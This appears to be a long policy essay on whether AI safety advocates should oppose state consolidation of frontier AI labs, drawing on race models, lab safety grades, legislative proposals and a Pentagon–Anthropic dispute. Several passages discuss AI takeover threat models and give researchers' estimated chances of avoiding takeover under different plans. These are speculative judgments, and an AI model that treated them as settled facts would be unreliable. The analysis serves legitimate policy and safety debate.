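# The case for AI safety advocates to oppose government consolidation of frontier AI labs

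## What government consolidation means

Government consolidation of frontier AI labs means bringing the companies that train the most capable general AI models under state control, so that officials decide what those companies train, who may use it and what safety work they do. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are now private businesses that compete to build more capable systems, and regulation covers only part of what they do. The most extreme form of consolidation is a state project, a single government-directed program that builds frontier AI, much as the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

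Since 2024, officials, senators, executives and journalists have proposed or predicted such a takeover, nearly always by the United States government. The idea appeals to some safety advocates, people inside and outside the labs who work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, because a government in control could in principle stop the race. Others who fear the same catastrophe think state control would make it more likely. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because the usual word, "nationalization", suggests a change in share ownership, which on its own does little to make an AI system safe or dangerous.

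The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, offers a better starting point. It treats the issue as one of custody, release authority, access and decision rights, with the formal seizure of a company as the outer edge of a long continuum. For safety purposes, four decisions matter most:

- Training: which models to build, how large and how fast.
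- Release: whether and when a model leaves the lab.
- Access: who may use a model, and who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.
- Safety: which tests to run, and which results should stop the work.

Consolidation has happened once officials can direct most of the four decisions, by whatever legal route. A regulator who can forbid a release on published grounds has limited the lab's decision, whereas an official who can order a release or the next training run has taken the decision over.

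### From reporting rules to a state project

Governments have many ways to gain influence over a lab, and most of them leave the company in private hands.

| Arrangement | What officials gain | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Knowledge of training runs, test results and computing clusters | The lab, on all four decisions |
| Defense contracts | A large customer's leverage over access and product design | The lab, though refusal costs it more each year |
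| Approval rules | A veto over some training runs, releases or users | The lab proposes and officials may refuse |
| Equity stake | Anything from dividends to control of the board | Depends on votes and board seats |
| Operational integration | Classified development, secure sites, a say over computing capacity | Officials on access and much safety work, and increasingly on training |
| State project | Full command of staff, computers and models | Officials, on all four decisions |

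The US government has already tried the approach in the first row. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Cairo Review nonetheless expects American policy to move in stages from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, with outright takeover as a last resort after a failure or a crisis. It names four events that could speed up this process: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

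Since 2024, people in AI safety circles have called this gradual path "soft nationalization", meaning that state control grows through contracts, reporting rules, export controls and similar powers, without a change of ownership. People who expect it point out that some labs belong to companies worth over a trillion dollars, that a purchase or seizure would start years of litigation, and that the government can get most of what it wants more cheaply. The American government has taken comparable steps in other industries. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and in 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private shareholders kept their stock.

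No single step on this path has to look like a takeover, so an advocate who waits for a nationalization bill may wait too long. But safety advocates have asked for much of what is in the upper rows of the table, including mandatory testing and incident reports. Opposing every row would mean opposing regulation in general. The case against consolidation therefore has to be about the lower rows, or about a gradual move from the upper rows to the lower ones.

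### Four hard cases

In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, agreed to give the federal government a stake of about 10%. The terms gave the government much less power than President Trump implied when he announced that the country "fully owns and controls" that share, as eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker* reported. According to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), the government took no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If anything, that pledge strengthens the existing managers. Intel's filing, quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, warned that the holding reduces the voting and governance rights of other stockholders.

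The Intel stake is therefore not consolidation, because it would not have given officials control of any of the four decisions even if Intel were a frontier lab. But it does give a later government something to build on. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported that progressives are already considering how to use the stakes they might inherit after the 2028 election for their own goals. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gave that count in late November 2026 and named the AI chipmaker Nvidia as a possible addition.

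President Trump's remarks about the labs themselves are harder to classify because he gave no terms. On June 5, 2026, he said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and spoke of making them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had been pitching a public stake to administration officials for months. By July he was reportedly suggesting a 5% stake in each leading AI company, which Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, described as equity for US sovereign funds. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

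A silent 5% stake would share profits and, like the Intel stake, would fail the test. It could still affect safety, because a government that earns more when the labs grow has a reason to regulate them gently. A "partnership" with board seats and a say over releases would be different, and the president's remarks don't make clear which he meant.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan on June 2, three days before the president spoke, and introduced it on June 18 as S.4825. The bill has one sponsor, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but it deserves a close look because it is the most detailed American design for public control of the labs.

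The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts, and they would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the free-market think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury, so the Treasury's stake would stay at half. The bill applies this rule to every class of stock, which would stop founders from keeping control through shares with extra votes. Besides the labs, it covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics. A company like Google, with large businesses outside AI, would have 90 days to split off its AI business.

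A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue those goals against their company's financial interest, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

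Exactly half of the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, but not enough to force one through against a united opposition. In a company with many scattered shareholders, though, half of all shares will usually be a majority of the votes cast, because some shareholders never vote. Together with the directors and their freedom to put public goals above profit, this would give officials a reliable veto over training, release, access and safety, and often outright control, so the bill counts as consolidation.

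The Sanders bill would not create a state project, and it might not end the race between labs. One clause forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but an agreement among labs to slow down together looks very much like the coordination the clause forbids. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when directors at every company share the same goals. That seems right, but it also means the clause offers only weak protection for competition. The payments would also create pressure against a slowdown. The senator's office estimates that the $7 trillion fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year, and voters who receive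 those checks may object to a commission that shrinks them.

The commission's independence is also in doubt. Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The same wording protected Federal Trade Commission members, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Supreme Court struck that protection down on June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the ruling, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress may not shield members of such agencies from dismissal at will if they exercise executive power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, so a defender of the bill could argue that a body managing an investment fund resembles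 a central bank, but no court has tested that argument. If it failed, the president could fire at will the commissioners who control half the votes at every large American AI company.

In the last case, the government holds no shares in the lab but must approve each release. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, although an executive order that month had made pre-release review voluntary. Drug companies have long faced a similar requirement, since they cannot sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. People don't think of them as nationalized, because they choose what to research and the agency is constrained by statute and the courts. Requiring approval for a lab's releases is likewise not consolidation, because the lab loses the final say on only one of four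 decisions, and officials can only refuse a release.

Discretionary government approval could become consolidation without any change in the law. Officials who can withhold approval for any reason can trade it for concessions such as a list of permitted customers, a copy of the weights, or a change in what the lab trains next. The Cairo Review notes reports that AI executives already feel expected to offer officials early access and constant consultation around big launches, whether or not any rule requires it. A lab that needs such approval may be closer to state control than Intel, in which the government is a large shareholder.

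### How the proposal developed

The idea entered AI circles in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. This long essay predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought no startup could protect such a technology from Chinese spies or manage its military consequences. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

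In the first months of 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI drew wider public attention to the question. When asked about nationalization in March, Altman said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. But Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in the week of Sanders's announcement that he had been warning fellow executives for six months that nationalization was coming. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

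By August the arguments had moved well away from China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research would continue in something like the existing national laboratories, under congressional oversight, while data centers would run as regulated utilities, like water or electricity. The new agencies would limit training according to its public costs and benefits, and would aim for useful products instead of AGI.

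The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman made the more drastic demand of nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026). He called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and cited an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The legal obstacles are serious. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorized it.

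These proposals would use the labs for different purposes. The 2024 commission wanted a state program to speed up development, Senator Sanders wants the power to slow it down, and Schneier and his co-author would drop the pursuit of AGI. A safety advocate who supports nationalization in general cannot know which of these the government will choose, or whether the next administration will keep to it.

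### The safety case and the free-market case

The loudest opposition so far has come from people whose main worry is not catastrophe. Adam Thierer made their case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 8, 2026). He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which many firms try many ideas and customers find out which ones work. He says government ownership would replace that process with political judgment and harm innovation, competition and free speech. He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, which he defines as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. His definition of soft nationalization is narrower than the usual one, which doesn't require a stake. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

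A safety advocate can agree with Thierer's conclusion and reject most of his reasons. If a state project halved the pace of AI development, Thierer would count that as a heavy loss. Many safety advocates would count it as the best argument for the project, since researchers would have more time to learn how to control the systems they build. If the project instead combined every lab's staff and chips and doubled the pace, the free-market objection would be much weaker and the safety objection would become urgent. Thierer lists both nationalization and calls for a global ban on AI development as "extreme" proposals, so safety advocates who side with him against nationalization would oppose him on a ban.

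The two cases overlap in places. Both sides worry that officials will favor companies the government partly owns. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan for speeding up a "corporate-government fusion" and warned of a Chinese-style social credit system in America. Concentration of power, in which so few people hold AI capability and state authority that others can no longer check them, also frightens people who don't particularly favor markets. But the safety case has to rest on the risk of catastrophe and the loss of checks that might prevent one, not on slower products or lower returns to investors.

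### Three questions for every argument

A state project may be secretive, but that alone does not show that anyone should oppose consolidation, because labs keep secrets too and a legislature could write disclosure rules into the project's charter. Anyone arguing for opposition needs to answer three questions.

Advocates who oppose consolidation have to explain how putting officials in charge of training, release, access or safety would lead to the harm they predict, and at what point on the range from reporting rules to a state project that harm would begin. General distrust of government is not enough. If defense contracts alone would produce the harm, stopping consolidation will not prevent it.

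A harm from consolidation is a reason to prefer private labs only if it would be smaller in the private race. The comparison has to be with the race as it exists, including its secrecy, commercial pressure and growing ties to the military, rather than with an ideal market of careful, well-regulated companies.

**Could a well-designed state project avoid it?** Sanders's bill shows that designers can anticipate objections. It requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, bars commissioners from holding AI stocks, and limits each party to four of the seven seats. But the fate of its removal clause raises the question of whether a safeguard would survive the courts and later presidents. If a durable safeguard exists, the argument supports demanding it as a condition of state control rather than opposing state control outright.

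## The private race and the case for ending it

Safety advocates who want the state to take over the frontier labs usually start from the race between those labs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Labs that compete to build the most capable AI cut back on safety, because a lab that takes more care than its rivals falls behind.
2. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so it would lose nothing at home by being careful.
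3. It could therefore slow down or stop when its systems became dangerous.
4. A government answers to voters, who bear the risk, while a lab's managers answer to investors.

The argument for ending the race is strong partly because it doesn't require officials to be wiser than the labs' executives or to understand the technology better. Every lab may prefer a slower race, but none can slow down alone. Suppose an executive knows that a new model needs six more months of testing, and that a less careful rival is three months behind. If the executive waits, the rival's model comes out first with even less testing, so releasing early can look like the responsible choice.

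The ability to stop matters most during a fairly short period. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, places that period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable. On that view, a state project could move quickly for years and still be justified if it stopped for one year at the right time.

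In November 2026 this dilemma divided people who take the danger seriously. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a plan in which the more responsible companies accelerate as fast as they can, then use their lead to work on safety until a less careful rival is about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who simply want to win. Whoever is right, the exchange helps the case for consolidation, because putting worried people in charge of the labs won't end the race if even they conclude that they have to speed up.

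Some advocates add that private labs are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns, but this security problem would exist even if the labs weren't racing.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the claim that competition erodes safety into a small mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and these quantities describe their race:

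- The number of teams, n.
- Capability, c, which is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If µ is small, a team can win by taking risks.
- Safety level, s, which each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

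A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. Against that, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely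 by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is smaller than en. When µ is larger, skill matters so much that every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these risks when µ is 1:

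| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, teams that know more about capabilities run a higher risk than teams that know nothing. This surprised the authors, but a team that knows a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut corners. Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the danger here, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and building enough trust between the remaining teams that they can agree to take fewer risks.

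But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble here, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two.

The model is much less informative about a monopoly than about a race. Its formulas assume at least two teams, so setting n to 1 does not give the risk of a single project. By the model's logic, a lone team would choose complete safety, but only because the model includes no reason to hurry except competition between teams. A real project might hurry because of a president's deadline, a military need or a foreign competitor. The model also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a monopoly that took its time could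 still build a disastrous one by mistake.

The authors mention several other simplifications. Real teams have uncertain information about one another, may hate some rivals more than others, and don't know exactly how safe their own systems are. Real races also unfold over time, so teams can learn from accidents or make agreements. And the model has no regulator, though one could change the result as much as a merger would.

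### How the labs behave now

The best regular survey of the labs' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. They graded against absolute standards, so a company couldn't earn a good grade just by beating its rivals. The final scores are averages of their assessments.

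| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A score of 4.0 is an A. Existential safety, which concerns extreme risks such as losing control of an AI system, has the lowest scores of the six domains across the industry. Since the previous edition in December 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen.

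Some of the findings closely resemble the behavior in the model. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Russell said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

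The grades show that safety is poor during a race, but not that the race caused it, because there is no monopoly lab to compare with. In addition, ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Anthropic's score is four times xAI's even though both are in the same race, so managers evidently have a good deal of freedom to choose how careful to be.

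The three labs with the strongest models also have the three best grades. One possible explanation comes from the race model, in which teams that know only their own capability take fewer risks when they are stronger, because their strength gives them room to be careful. Another is that the leaders have more money for safety staff and attract more attention from critics. Either way, a takeover by the American government would leave much of the problem untouched, because four of the nine companies, including two of the three with failing grades, are based in China or Europe.

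### How much racing a merger would remove

Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western labs, but doubts that the reduction would be large. (It concludes that centralization is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but is very uncertain.) Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams inside one project can also race each other. Teams might compete for computing time or for the credit of building the next model, and a team that reports a safety problem might lose both.

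That could damage everyday safety work. But it is a weak objection to the main argument for consolidation, because a director can order two teams in the same organization to stop, while nobody has that authority over both OpenAI and Anthropic unless the government takes it.

A better objection to consolidation is that regulation could also slow every lab at once. The model supports this objection. In the case of five teams with a disaster risk of 80%, a regulator that could force all of them to keep their safety level at 0.9 or higher would reduce the risk to 10%, while merging the five teams into two would only reduce it to 50%. Each company could be careful without losing ground to the others, because the rule would bind them all.

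Real regulators can't directly measure a lab's safety level, and the United States doesn't yet have the necessary law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal proposals pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require a license before each release of an advanced model.

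The government has already held back releases by two rival labs without owning either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9. An earlier restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 arose from concern about its hacking abilities. These steps slowed releases but not training, and a dangerous model may do harm inside a lab before anyone releases it. A licensing law would also have to cover training runs and internal use to replace what a state project is supposed to provide.

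The record of regulation so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits and independent audits. Mistral, the leading AI company in the heavily regulated European Union, ranked last among the companies the institute assessed.

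Hadshar and Davidson concede that regulation may fail, because writing good rules for a young field is hard. If it does, the benefit of consolidation grows. Yet the same government would have to run the state project, and Forethought notes that either arrangement works well only if officials do their job well. Someone who thinks Congress can't write a competent licensing law needs to explain why it could write a competent charter for a national AI project. One possible explanation is that a project's director can correct mistakes by giving orders, whereas a regulator may need new legislation, but this helps only if the director wants to correct them.

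Competition can also reward safety, which Forethought calls a race to the top. Labs have an incentive to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers want safer products and can recognize them, labs also have a reason to build them. In one small example from the index, OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and working with more outside testers.

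This kind of competition seems most likely to improve what customers and critics can see. A lab can advertise its test results, but it can't easily profit from deciding not to build a product. Competition may therefore reward safety least when a lab ought to stop, which is the situation that matters most to the case for consolidation. Anthropic's grades, a B- for its safety framework and only a D+ for existential safety, are consistent with this but don't prove it.

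### Whether the project would stop

A single project could plausibly slow down if its only rivals were domestic, but China is also a rival. Combining American chips and staff in one project might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause. But Forethought warns that China might respond by centralizing its own program and speeding up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas slowed the American one. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the rivalry would get worse, although they allow that China may lack the computing power to respond.

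In the model, whether merging the American labs reduces the risk of disaster depends on how China responds. With two American labs and one Chinese lab, µ at 1, enmity at 0.5, and nobody knowing any lab's capability, the risk is 33%. Merging the American labs eliminates the risk if enmity stays at 0.5, but increases it to 50% if the merger alarms China enough to raise enmity to 1.

Domestic politics in the United States could also make a pause harder. A government that took over the labs to beat China would find it awkward to announce two years later that it was stopping while ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which covers how to reduce the risks of a government takeover of AGI development, treats this as a design problem. Its priorities include checking continuously whether the project is on course to control systems smarter than people, and keeping the freedom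 to turn away from rapid development if the evidence shows it isn't. These conditions are sensible, but they are needed because removing domestic rivals only makes a pause possible. The project also needs a reason to pause and people with the authority to order it.

### What safety advocates have proposed

Safety-minded supporters of state control give different reasons for it. Aschenbrenner emphasized security and military decisions. The racing model's argument for mergers was that fewer competitors usually means less risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated how much time different arrangements would leave for safety work. In one of his scenarios, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. A leading company relying on its own advantage would have two to nine months, while strong international cooperation would provide ten years.

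Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan that safety advocates have produced for slowing the race. Its recommendation, called Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the United States and China, with each country inspecting the other's data centers. Nearly all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with today's leaders.

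Plan A gives governments a lot of power without consolidating the labs, which makes it much closer to a very strict licensing system than to a state project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba would go on training models and selling access to them. They would have to work in monitored data centers and stay under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. Officials could therefore forbid a training run that would exceed the limit, but companies would still choose what to build below it.

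Plan A makes everyone's research public and uses the information to enforce an agreement. In the racing model, knowing more about rivals generally leads teams to take more risks, but those teams have no way to bind one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the model's equilibrium.

One reader objected, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, that the scenario ignores the possibility of the US government taking over the companies. The reader thought politicians would find a takeover hard to resist and doubted that private ownership could survive a deal with China. The AI Futures Project had sketched something close to a takeover as its Plan B. As *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes it, the major American labs merge into one project that the president ultimately controls, while the United States sabotages China's program and spends the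 resulting lead on safety.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has estimated how each plan would turn out if a government or lab attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column, which Hamamoto also reports, gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
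|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China, use the lead for safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation and export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

These are one researcher's judgments, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Still, they support a serious argument for consolidation, which is that Plan A will probably never happen and Plan B doubles the chance of avoiding a takeover compared with the full-speed race.

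But domestic regulation gets most of the same benefit. It comes within five percentage points of Plan B on avoiding a takeover, and Lifland gives both plans the same 25% chance of leading to a great future. Regulation also avoids the risk of war that comes with sabotage. The authors also worry that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The table can't settle the matter, though, because it has no estimate for a merger without sabotage. The four premises describe that kind of national project, one that leaves China's program alone and uses its lead to slow down.

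### Voters and the speed of AI

Even a project that could slow down might not do what the public wants. Ackerman, who is not a safety advocate, bases his case for nationalization mainly on democratic control. He mocks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only when it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This is unfair, since a threshold for government action doesn't permit a company to cause smaller disasters. But he has a point that companies shouldn't decide how much danger the public must accept.

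Elections may come too late to affect the most important decision. Lifland estimates that AI would go from automating coding to being able to take over in about one year if the labs race, and in two or three years under Plan B. A president's term is four years, so the whole dangerous period could begin and end before voters could replace the person in charge of the project, although a midterm election might fall within it.

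Voters would also have no more power over a state project than they already have over regulation, since they elect the same president and Congress in both cases. If they want a slower race, they can vote for people who will pass a licensing law. Accountability to voters is a good reason for the public to set limits on the labs, but it doesn't show that officials should run them.

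## Military priorities

If the United States government took over the frontier labs, the defense establishment would be the most likely to run them. This worries many safety advocates because armed forces and the agencies that supply them reward speed and advantage over rivals. A lab under their control might support safety work when it made a system more useful but override it whenever it caused a delay.

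The odds of a defense-run project depend on what prompts the takeover. Aschenbrenner and the commission that proposed a Manhattan-style program were both thinking of China, and a project that began in a military rivalry would almost certainly answer to defense officials. The Pentagon is already a large customer of the labs, having signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025.

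A takeover after a market collapse might have different priorities. Schneier and his co-author would run OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat like the national laboratories, and the goals of Senator Sanders's commission don't include military advantage. But most of the national laboratories belong to the Energy Department, which also makes the country's nuclear weapons, and even a formally civilian agency can have the military as its most important customer.

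### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, is the clearest evidence of what American defense leaders now reward. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it on January 9, told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

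In AI safety, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, so the sentence reads like an instruction to deploy systems that may not pursue them. But Hegseth may instead have been telling commanders not to wait until every office agreed. He doesn't define the term, and elsewhere in the six-page memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another.

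His specific orders leave less doubt about his priorities:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when they choose AI systems.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Seven flagship projects report every month on how fast they deploy AI.
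- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" language, so that a company's own usage policy cannot rule out a legal military use.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. None of the metrics he ordered for the projects counts accidents or failed safety tests.

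The memo is about adopting AI, though, so it is weaker evidence about how the department would build it. The Pentagon buys models that labs have already trained and tested, so Hegseth could assume somebody else had done most of the safety work. The director of a state project could not assume that. The director would also sometimes have to decide whether to stop a training run, a decision the memo doesn't discuss. Hegseth preferred competition between small teams to central planning, which suggests he had no state project in mind. A later secretary could also withdraw the strategy.

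Still, the memo shows that the department's leaders see a test that delays deployment as an obstacle, and that they want the power to remove it unless Congress has required it. If the same officials ran a lab, they would probably bring that attitude to decisions about release and access, and to the safety tests before a release. They might also bring it to training, but that is much less certain.

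### The Anthropic dispute

The demand for "any lawful use" had already caused a conflict with Anthropic when Hegseth signed the memo. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the military used Claude. At first, the department didn't treat the restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting,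 and then the agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow the two prohibited uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

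On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

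Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

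The department wrote its justification afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page risk analysis on the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the day after that. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

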